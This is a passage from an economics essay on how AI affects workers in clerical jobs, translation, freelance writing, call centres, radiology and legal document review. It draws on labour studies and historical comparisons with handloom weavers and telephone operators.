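| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Interpreters and translators | 53,000 | 82% | 29 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 50% | 99 |
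| Web and digital interface designers | 111,000 | 68% | 100 |

Secretaries, office clerks and medical secretaries account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of the whole group are women. Translators have the highest exposure in the table, but they score just too high on capacity to adapt to be counted.

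These workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. They make up 3.9 per cent of employment in the average American town or city, and between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent in nine places out of ten. Large cities have the most such workers, but the share is highest in college towns such as Laramie in Wyoming and state capitals such as Frankfort in Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The share is low in San Jose and Seattle. A secretary in Laramie may have few other large employers to turn to, and the university's choice of software could matter more there than the national labour market.

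The finding that exposed workers are mostly adaptable depends heavily on their savings. Across occupations, exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skill. Savings let people search for longer and cover their expenses through a bad year, but in the research that Manning and Aguirre review, they have little effect on the pay of the next job. A financial analyst with a high score can probably afford to be unemployed but may not have another job to move into. The index also scores each occupation by its typical worker, so a young clerk with savings gets the same score as an older one in debt. Nobody has yet checked the index against what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI.

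### Whether AI closes the exits

The telephone dial automated connecting calls but not typing letters, so a young woman who could not become an operator could become a typist. A language model can draft, translate and file letters, and answer the replies. Administrative support, with 17.8 million workers, has the highest average exposure to AI of any major occupational group in Manning and Aguirre's data, and a displaced secretary's nearest alternatives are mostly in the same group.

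Suppose 100 secretaries lose their jobs to software when there are 80 vacancies in other office work and 40 elsewhere. If the software can only do secretarial work, there are enough vacancies for all of them. If it also halves the vacancies in other office work, only 80 remain, and the secretaries must compete for them with people who lost those other office jobs. The transferability formula misses this because it counts a similar occupation as an exit whether or not the same software can do its work. Growth forecasts correct for this only to the extent that forecasters anticipated the effects of AI. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that workers whose skills transfer well today might find those skills redundant in many occupations at once.

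Displaced workers can also crowd into jobs with little exposure to AI. Manning and Aguirre give the example of child care, which could change a great deal if enough clerical workers moved into it. Newcomers lowered the cotton weavers' pay in the same way.

Feigenbaum and Gross expect most of today's automation to take longer than a telephone exchange's switch to dial, which would give young people time to choose other careers. AT&T's ninety-year transition shows that a machine may not spread as soon as it works, and the work in many offices is as interconnected as that of a telephone exchange. A hospital that automates its medical secretaries' work still has to fit the software to its records, billing and legal duties. But AI needs no new wires or handsets. In 1930, eleven years after AT&T's first dial installation, 32 per cent of its telephones had dials. By December 2025, three years after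 the release of ChatGPT, 38 per cent of American workers were using language models, according to a survey that Manning and Aguirre cite. The comparison is loose, because using a tool is far from replacing a worker with it, but it suggests that jobs could change much sooner after a usable machine arrives than they did for operators.

The more important part of the counter-argument is that other work will grow. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate a model of the whole American labour market in which workers have several kinds of skill, learn on the job and can change occupation at a cost. As AI improves in the model, clerical occupations shrink sharply, while construction and manufacturing become more important. In the middle scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the gap between high and low earners narrows by about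 a quarter.

AI narrows the gap between more and less skilled workers mainly by making tasks easier, so that less skilled people can do jobs they couldn't do before. This gives displaced workers options that earlier machines did not. A displaced clerk who writes poorly might, with AI's help, do work that once required a good writer. But the pay for such work falls because many others can now do it too, and the occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones whose relative wages fall furthest. Verbal skills lose the most value, which hurts translators.

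These gains depend on workers taking up AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the rise in average wages falls from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. They also assume a perfectly competitive labour market, in which workers receive the full value of what they add. Factory hands in 1820 did not receive that, and a secretary in a town with one large employer would not either. Gains vary most among older workers, some of whom happen to have the skills that AI leaves valuable.

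The scale of the change may matter as much as its speed. A city's cutover to dial telephones removed about 2 per cent of young women's jobs there. If AI displaced one in ten of the 37.1 million most exposed American workers, about 2.6 per cent of the entire workforce would lose their jobs, a shock of similar relative size but in every city at once. The history of telephone operators gives some reason to expect that newcomers would find other work after such a shock, provided the economy is not in a slump. It gives much less reason to expect the same for a 50-year-old clerk, and it cannot show what would happen if AI displaced half of the most exposed workers.

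## Knowledge work bought one step at a time

When trade was bad, a Lancashire merchant gave his handloom weavers less yarn or offered them less per piece. He did not need to dismiss them, and they bore the loss at home. Agencies that buy translations by the word, websites that buy articles from freelancers and insurers that contract out their telephone calls are in much the same position, because they already buy one link of the chain separately. A client who buys a single link only has to stop ordering, whereas an employer who automates part of an accountant's job has to decide what to do with the rest of it.

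### Translators who now check

Until recently, a television company that wanted Czech subtitles went to an agency, which paid a freelancer to translate the script. Many agencies now run the script through software and pay a freelancer to correct the result, a job called machine translation post-editing. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the subtitler Petr Čermoch says that one big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts says that agencies in her field cut the rate per word by about half.

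How much income a subtitler loses from such a cut depends on how much faster checking is than translating. A subtitler who translated six minutes of video an hour earned $30 at the old rate, and has to check 20 minutes an hour to earn the same at the new one. Agencies expect checkers to work much faster, but a careful checker has to read the original and the machine's version side by side. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, calls this "two or three times harder than pure translation work". These are the views of a few translators with reason to be angry, but they fit the idea that people revise a text faster when they wrote the draft themselves. A checker can also speed up by letting mistakes through, and viewers who don't know the original language will rarely notice.

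Survey evidence on income is limited. Eurozine reports that in a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, of its members, more than 40 per cent of the translators who replied said generative AI had already reduced their income. Translators who had lost work were probably more likely to reply.

Official American data show a similar decline. The number of interpreters and translators rose steeply until about 2010, when Google Translate took off, then hardly grew, and has fallen markedly in the last five years. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of all American employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical pay has dropped below the national average for the first time. These figures cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse. New translation projects on the major online marketplaces fell by almost half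 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's index.

Timing alone cannot prove that software caused the slowdown. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two Oxford economic historians, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. The two confirmed the result with an instrumental variable, which isolates differences in Google Translate use that the fortunes of local translators could not have caused. In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that the effect was about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than might otherwise have emerged. Manning and Aguirre count 53,000 interpreters and translators in the United States, so the occupation might have been about 50 percent larger. Employers never created most of the missing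 jobs, so the loss hurt people hoping to enter the trade more than those already in it.

The national total is less certain than the local pattern, because translators can easily work for clients in other cities. Nearly all of the period also came before ChatGPT. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* studies the effect of an earlier improvement in the software, Google Translate's switch to neural networks, on a large online labour market in 2016 and 2017. After the switch, freelance translators sold fewer translations, both in total and per person, and the effect was stronger for texts with analytical elements.

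Cheaper translation could still bring in enough new orders to keep translators busy, depending on what the buyer is deciding. Subtitles are a negligible part of the cost of a television series. At the rates Čermoch quotes, the freelancer's fee for a 50-minute episode fell from $250 to $75, a saving too small to bring a channel new subscribers. But when a company is deciding whether to offer a series in Czech at all, translation may be most of the extra cost, so lower rates could lead it to subtitle more programmes in more languages. Weaving was a much larger link than subtitling, since weavers and manufacturers together took about a third of the price of printer's cloth.

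Suppose an agency passes the whole cut on to its clients, making subtitles 70 per cent cheaper, and checkers work twice as fast as translators did. Clients would then have to order twice as many minutes of video to keep everyone busy, which requires a price elasticity of only about 0.6. Each subtitler would still earn 40 per cent less per hour, because twice the output at $1.50 brings in $3 in the time that used to bring in $5. If the agency keeps the saving, clients have no reason to order more, and half of the subtitlers lose their work.

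Frey notes that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or about 10 per cent. Consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over the same years, so real revenue fell slightly. People almost certainly translated far more text than before, with software doing the additional work. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5 per cent. Sellers benefited from cheaper translation, as editors and designers did in the guidebook chain, but translators did none of the extra translating.

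The translator's job was a weak bundle of tasks, because agencies could separate drafting from checking once software produced passable drafts. Checking may not last as a job either. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse this work, less skilled people are taking their place, and more companies now use machine translations unchecked.

The most obvious alternative for a translator is another job that needs a second language, but employers have been asking for language skills less often. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that better machine translation reduced demand for all the languages they examined, including Spanish, Chinese and German. The decline was milder in computing and engineering, but few translators are trained in those fields.

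Like handloom weavers, translators work at home for piece rates that an intermediary can cut, and cheaper newcomers are entering their trade. The popular account of the weavers, in which machines drove down their pay, fits translators better. Most of the fall in the weavers' pay came while power looms were rare and the number of weavers was still growing. In the United States, translators' pay and numbers have declined together after software started doing the same work.

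### Freelance writing and illustration

An article from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, explains why AI should affect short contracts on the freelance platform Upwork before it affects ordinary jobs. Employment contracts adjust slowly and bundle many tasks, but a client who gets a product description from a chatbot doesn't post a project for it.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that freelancers on the platform in the most affected occupations lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT, and also after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. According to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*, they were 1.2 per cent less likely to get any work in a given month and took on 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. These losses are modest, but they followed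 the release of models far weaker than today's.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extend the record to March 2026. They tracked the 2.26 million contracts won since 2021 by 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022. They measured AI exposure with the index of Eloundou and colleagues, counting only tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up. Translation scored highest, and audio and music production was among the unexposed categories.

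After ChatGPT came out, demand for freelancers in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 per cent compared with the unexposed ones. The gap was 9.6 per cent in the last four quarters of the data, so it was still widening more than three years later. An earlier study by Demirci and colleagues, cited by Siddiq and Zhang, found that clients also posted fewer of the jobs most prone to automation after the release.

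The 7 per cent probably understates the damage. Because more than half of the quarterly counts are zero, Siddiq and Zhang measure the change in the number of contracts plus one. A 7 per cent fall on that measure means losing about 8 per cent of contracts for someone with ten a quarter, but about 14 per cent for someone with one. The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, and those people had probably lost more work than most. The figure comes from a straight line fitted through 102 categories, so it may not match the change in any particular category. These are plausible reasons why the estimate is so much smaller than the near-halving of new translation projects.

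Siddiq and Zhang also examined what made clients choose one freelancer over another. They used four kinds of information on each freelancer's profile to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win each quarter: self-description, education and past employment, ratings from earlier clients, and hourly rate. They calculated how much each kind contributed to the prediction, averaging over every combination of the others. In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of the first three fell by about 7.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release, compared with unexposed categories, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 per cent.

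Some of that fall is arithmetic, because the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, which itself fell. The growing weight of price is harder to explain that way, and two further tests support it. Freelancers with strong records lost more of their advantage in exposed categories, and clients there moved more of their orders to cheaper freelancers. Average pay can therefore drop without anybody lowering their rate. For example, if a client gives six jobs in ten to freelancers charging $40 an hour and the rest to freelancers charging $20, the average rate is $32. If the proportions reverse, the average falls to $28.

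Skill protected some handloom weavers for decades because power looms took over plain cloth before fine cloth. It seems to protect freelancers less. Clients apparently expect AI to even out differences in quality between freelancers, and Siddiq and Zhang report that Hui and colleagues found the largest losses among top freelancers.

A client who orders an article or a logo is usually buying the finished piece, so the freelancer's fee is nearly all of the price (s is close to one). Employment then grows only if demand for such pieces is elastic. None of these studies measured that elasticity, but the number of contracts fell, so any additional demand did not go to the freelancers.

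Each contract covers a narrow piece of work, but one freelancer can take on many kinds. Chin and colleagues found that Upwork postings involving AI combined more tasks and had larger budgets, which could help freelancers who can do these broader projects. Freelancers can also change their line of work much more easily than a weaver, who could not turn a loom into a spinning mill. An illustrator can start offering presentation design in an afternoon, but this helps only if software does not already do it well.

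### Whole projects and the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, went beyond exposure scores and tested whether AI could deliver a complete piece of freelance work. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers on Upwork. Each came with a written brief and the files needed for the job. The projects include architecture, product design, game development and data analysis, and half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours and cost more than $200.

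An AI agent, a model that can use a computer to do a job by itself, gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare the two results. The agent passes if most of them judge that its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. It earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so it had succeeded mainly at cheaper projects. Failed submissions included corrupted files and an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

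A client can save money with AI that fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and the client needs 20 minutes, worth $20, to judge an attempt by AI. The client tries AI first and hires the freelancer only if the attempt fails:

expected cost = $20 + (1 − success rate) × $200

| AI's success rate | Expected cost when trying AI first | Projects left for freelancers, out of 100 |
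|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | $215, so the client goes straight to a freelancer | 100 |
| 21% | $178 | 79 |
| 41.3% (best agent, November 2026) | $137 | 59 |

Trying AI first saves clients money once it succeeds more than one time in ten. On these figures, freelancers would have lost no projects in October 2025 and two fifths of them by November 2026. Clients would then have to order 70 per cent more projects for freelancers to have as many as before. Since the average cost of a project falls by only 31 per cent, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.4.

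The example ignores the cost of running the AI and assumes that the client can recognise good work. The evaluators took about 11 minutes per comparison, but they had the freelancer's finished version as a reference. A client who cannot tell whether a building plan is sound has more reason to pay a professional from the start.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that is hard to test this way, such as tutoring, managing a project with a team, and search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. The briefs were unusually complete because the professional who had done each job supplied its brief and files. In ordinary freelance work, finding out what the client wants can take much of the time. Freelancers whose work depends on dealing with people may therefore be safer than the average score on the index implies.

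Mazeika and colleagues add that an AI with general skills, unlike an electronic calculator, may also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers move into. An illustrator who moves into data visualisation would be competing with the same software, which could already do that work well in 2025.

### Call centres

Many companies answer their own customers' calls. The United States had 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics places only 8 per cent of them in business support services, the industry that includes outside call centres. Other companies buy call answering as a separate link in the chain, often from abroad. In the Philippines, contact centres and related business services employed 1.68 million people in 2025.

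*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after more than a decade without such a fall, and the latest drop is the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely cause, though other changes specific to call centres could have contributed.

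Yet the Philippine industry reported adding about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7 per cent. In his Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan warns that such totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, because firms may cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired more without AI. The industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, across call centres and information technology, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the old target was too ambitious, and notes that proposed American restrictions on offshoring may also be discouraging clients.

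Both sets of figures can be right. If the world's call centre work shrank by 5 per cent while the Philippine share rose from 20 to 22 per cent, Philippine employment would grow by 4.5 per cent. The Philippine figure also stops at the end of 2025, before the steepest fall in Revelio's data.

AI may even have helped move work to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". On this view, translation software takes work from translators but makes it easier for agents abroad to serve foreign customers. Cheap translation would then complement the agents' work, as cheap yarn complemented weaving, until software can also handle the calls.

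Other offshore centres have not shared in the growth. Employment in Jamaica's outsourcing sector fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry's association attributes the fall to low productivity, Hurricane Melissa and a shortage of suitable workers. An industry trying to attract clients has some reason to prefer temporary explanations, but the hurricane was real. The case shows how much national employment can change for reasons other than AI.

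Making customer calls cheaper to answer does little to increase their number. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person answers it and pennies when AI does. Suppose an insurance customer pays $600 a year and calls twice, at $5 a call. Support is then less than 2 per cent of the price. If AI made support free and the insurer passed on the saving, sales would rise by only 2.5 per cent at a price elasticity of 1.5. The post concludes that there "really is a lump of calls to answer". This is roughly true for the world as a whole, because cheaper support doesn't cause people to lose more parcels. One country can still gain by taking calls from another.

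If the number of calls is fixed, even a tool that only helps agents reduces how many agents are needed. In research that Punongbayan cites, AI assistance raised the number of problems support agents solved per hour by 15 per cent, with the largest gains for the least experienced. The same calls would then need only 87 of every 100 agents. Clients and operators expect far larger savings. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent.

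The agent's bundle is stronger than the subtitler's because nobody knows in advance what a caller will need. The LessWrong post mentions a few companies that dismissed call centre staff and soon rehired them, and says that customers strongly prefer dealing with people. If AI answers the simple questions, the remaining calls are harder. HR Dive reports that American business services and consulting firms pay newly hired customer service agents 42 per cent more than long-serving ones. Payscale's analysts attribute this to high turnover, a shortage of candidates and a growing need for expertise. The finding is specific to that sector, and employers in some others reward long service, but it suggests that staying in the job does not guarantee a share of the gains.

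High turnover lets employers shrink without many dismissals, so future applicants are likely to lose out first. Workers who leave find other jobs, but rarely better ones. In Revelio's data on middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of former call centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product) or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and AI could automate much of that work too.

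Call centre agents differ from handloom weavers in most other respects. They usually earn a wage at a workplace, and an operator that loses a client can move them to another client's calls. The weavers' trade was also overcrowded before the machines arrived, whereas call centres were still expanding until the end of 2023. Losing this work would hurt people starting out the most. Call centres have been one of the more reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries, especially for women and young people, and the office jobs still growing there mostly go to other people.

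## Knowledge work done inside larger jobs

Hospitals, law firms and software companies mostly hire people for jobs that cover several links in the production chain, unlike the clients of translators and call centres. Radiologists, lawyers and software developers have lost or are losing part of their work to machines, but all three occupations have survived. National employment totals may still hide losses among people who did only the automated part.

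### Radiology since the 2016 forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because algorithms would soon do it better. The forecast seemed plausible because scans are digital and the question is often simply whether a disease is present. A year later CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared more than 700 radiology models.

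Radiologists have still prospered. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Mousa puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent over the same period, so the real gain was about 9 per cent. Fortune (2026) gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000, and reports 4,333 open posts in March 2026, with posts taking 130 days on average to fill.

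Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS) answered, puts the shortfall at 32 per cent, or 2,313 full-time consultants. The College represents radiologists and wants more of them, but reporting delays also suggest a shortage. More than a million scans in 2024/25 waited more than 28 days for a report.

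A typical cleared model looks for one finding in one type of image, which is much less than a radiologist does when reading a scan. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 per cent of the total, and a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover an ordinary day's work. This limit may not last. In June 2026 the FDA gave two devices its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not allow sales. Both devices process a whole chest X-ray and draft the report for a radiologist to check (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). One of them covers more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

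### How much of the job is reading

People who argue that radiologists are safe from automation often say that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans. The figure, 36 per cent, comes from a study in autumn 2012. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, an observer followed 14 radiologists through their working days at three Vancouver-area hospitals. Other sources give larger shares.

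| Where | How researchers measured it | Share of time spent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver area, 2012 | an observer followed 14 hospital radiologists | 36% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | census of all NHS departments | 48% |
| United States, 2025 model | average of two observational studies, including Vancouver | 67%, counting the time spent performing studies |
| Ireland, 2009 | survey of 28 public hospital departments | about 68%, the time left after other duties |

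The American figure comes from Langlotz's *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025) and the Irish one from *Review of the Irish Radiology Workforce*. Langlotz used the same Vancouver observations but reached a share almost twice as large, partly by including the time radiologists spend performing examinations. The second study in the average followed one trainee specialist at an academic hospital.

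The share of radiologists' time spent reading scans limits how much time faster reading can save. If software doubled reading speed, a hospital could do the same work with 82 of every 100 radiologists if reading took 36 per cent of their time, and with 67 if it took 67 per cent. To keep all 100 busy, demand would have to grow by 22 per cent in the first case and by 50 per cent in the second.

An average also hides the radiologists who only read scans. Teleradiology companies report scans for hospitals remotely, and in Britain 654 consultants now do most of their work for them, more than twice as many as five years ago. They make up about a tenth of the consultants registered to practise, and three quarters of them took their medical degrees abroad. Another three in ten NHS consultants do some of this work part-time. NHS departments send out 28 per cent of their CT scans (cross-sectional X-rays)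 and 24 per cent of their MRI scans. Hospitals buy the reading of these scans separately, and a machine that read scans well could replace nearly all of a teleradiologist's job.

### Why there is so much to read

Complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 9 per cent in England in the year to March 2025, while the number of consultants in Britain rose by only 4.3 per cent from 2024 to 2025. The College attributes the growth in scanning to an older population, new screening programmes and medical guidelines that call for more images. Emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, although visits per person hardly changed.

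None of these reasons is a result of faster reading, so the radiologists' good years are weak evidence that automating a link creates work for the people around it. AI has not made reading faster in most British departments. Of those that use AI to help interpret images, 13 per cent said it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change.

A better test of demand is the switch from film to digital images around 2000. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and by 98 per cent for CT within a year. Elsewhere, the typical wait for an X-ray report on patients leaving the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008 Americans with insurance had 60 per cent more scans per person, and Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs. Insured patients pay little of the price, so the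 main change for them and their doctors was a shorter wait. Scanners also improved in those years, and some of the growth in scans would have happened anyway.

Waits for scan results are growing again. Radiology Business' *Hospital CEO ready to replace radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the time to get a scan interpreted has more than doubled in a decade, which researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute take as a sign that radiologists have reached full capacity. Each scan also contains more to look at, and the number of images per full-time radiologist rose by 399 per cent between 2009 and 2022, according to *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*. Faster reading would therefore shorten the queue before it left any radiologists idle.

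Using AI to speed up scanning, the step before reading, has already added to radiologists' work in some hospitals, as machine spinning once added to weavers' work. Among British departments with such AI, 32 per cent said it had increased their workload and 16 per cent said it had reduced it. The College thinks this is probably because faster scanners produce more scans to report. The people who operate the scanners are also scarce. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, counts 2,920 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Their median pay is about $142,000, and the job does not require a bachelor's degree.

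### Imperfect software, regulators and insurers

Demand keeps radiologists busy, yet hospitals that are desperate for them have not handed more scan reading to machines, partly because the software often performs worse outside the laboratory. A model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital it was not trained on, and one radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

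Even accurate software does not always help the doctor who uses it. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, describe an MIT experiment with a tool that outperformed two thirds of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their results on average. They often overruled the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) finds that, in its hospital data from everyday use, radiologists' reports agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's flags for clots in the lung. Radiologists had to look at the scans to reject the rest, about one in six.

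Breast screening shows how payment can spread a poor tool. In 2001 Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, began paying radiologists about $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with computer assistance. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. Yet in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying the extra fee in 2018.

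Breast screening is also where the software has since improved most clearly. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) cite two large trials in which AI took over much of the second reading and human reading fell by 44 and 46 per cent, with equivalent accuracy. American radiologists normally read mammograms alone, so hospitals there can reduce human reading by a similar amount only by leaving some scans with no human reader.

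The FDA makes it difficult for AI to read scans without a doctor. Software that assists a doctor only has to match a product already on the market, but makers of software that works alone have to prove, among other things, that it will reject any image it cannot assess. In April 2026, according to BioWorld, the agency turned down a request from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some makers of diagnostic AI from part of its review. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, thinks regulation is now the main obstacle. Futurism quotes him as saying that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Katz's example was breast screening, where the evidence for AI is stronger than in the rest of radiology.

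European regulators have gone further. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that in September 2026 the company Vara received certification for software that reports normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's review. In Britain, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues for doing the same with chest X-rays, which account for about 40 per cent of all diagnostic imaging.

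Liability would remain a problem even if regulators agreed. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and many insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. A single faulty program could harm thousands of patients, far more than a careless doctor would. But a supplier can take on this risk. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, compensates clinics for the system's errors if the clinics follow its instructions. Liability therefore makes working without a radiologist more expensive, but not impossible.

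Payment rules also affect which tools hospitals use. American doctors' use of AI to measure plaque in heart arteries rose from 1.9 to 7.1 per cent of relevant scans in two quarters, after private insurers agreed to cover it in October 2025 and it received a permanent billing code in January 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026). A radiologist who earns a fee per reading loses income when a machine does the reading, while a Danish hospital radiologist on a salary does not. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) uses this contrast to show that doctors can have different incentives to use the same software, but it does not claim to identify their motives.

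### Who would lose if reading became much faster

Langlotz estimates that AI could cut American radiologists' working hours by 33 per cent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. Most of the saving would come from software that drafts reports and from leaving normal mammograms and X-rays to machines. Many of the estimate's inputs are Langlotz's own judgement, because few studies have measured them. Langlotz expects growth in scans to more than offset the saving, so that radiologists keep their jobs.

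If each scan takes 33 per cent less time, the number of scans has to grow by 49 per cent in five years to fill the same hours. Langlotz says that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, which is about 41 per cent in five years. At that pace, hours would fall by about 5 per cent. Langlotz describes the 33 per cent estimate as the upper end of what is likely, since hospitals will adopt the tools gradually and some will not adopt them.

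The shortage protects radiologists more than the growth does. Britain has 4,862 full-time consultant radiologists, including temporary ones, and the College says it needs about 7,175. A 33 per cent saving, if it held in Britain, would lower that need to about 4,800, close to the number already at work.

But the College counts the radiologists that patients need, regardless of how many hospitals can pay for. In 2025, 38 per cent of British departments had a hiring freeze, double the share a year earlier. Hospitals also spent £362 million on outsourced reading, overtime and temporary staff, enough to pay 3,033 consultants. A hospital whose own staff could read faster would probably cut that bill first, and two thirds of it goes to outside companies. Radiologists who only read scans for those companies would then lose work, while hospital departments stayed the same size. So far, though, the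 companies are still growing.

Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi expects the profession to grow with demand for scans. Beger expects fewer radiologists, with harder and better jobs. Agten expects a small, highly paid group of specialists, a second group that performs procedures such as guiding needles, and a large group working remotely who check AI reports for little more than a trainee's pay. The last group would resemble the subtitlers who now correct machine translations. When they published the descriptions online, some readers objected that European law requires a radiologist to sign every report. Vara's certification suggests that this protection is already weakening for normal breast screens.

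Trainees may feel the change before consultants. They learn on simple scans, which hospitals already tend to outsource, and 55 per cent of the British directors worry that this leaves trainees too few. Software that clears normal scans would leave them fewer still. Young doctors do not seem discouraged, since about 11 applied for each British training place in 2025, compared with 4 in 2013.

### Document review and junior lawyers

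In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the case. Someone has to review the documents, often hundreds of thousands of emails, and decide which are relevant and which are confidential between lawyer and client. Law firms once gave most of this reading to junior lawyers and billed clients for their hours. As the volume of email grew, clients objected to the bills, and firms moved the work to cheaper offices abroad and to contract lawyers, hired by the project through agencies for much less. Document review was therefore already a separate link in the chain before software could do it.

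Predictive coding software came next. An experienced lawyer marks a sample of documents, and the program uses them to rank the rest. A 2011 comparison by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that such methods could match or beat full human review while people read only about 2 per cent of the documents. A federal judge in New York approved the approach in 2012. If a reviewer gets through 50 documents an hour, a million documents take 20,000 hours, which is a year's work for ten people. Reading 2 per cent of them takes 400 hours. Lawsuits would have to involve fifty times as many documents to keep all ten reviewers busy.

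By then, lawyers at the largest firms had little document review left to lose. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Dana Remus and Frank Levy used billing records to show that it took up only about 4 per cent of their time. These lawyers still did the work before and after review, deciding what to ask the other party for and building an argument from what turned up. Cheaper review probably helped them, since it left clients with more of their budget for everything else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 865,000 American lawyers in 2024 and expected 4 per cent more by 2034, but many things besides document review affect that number.

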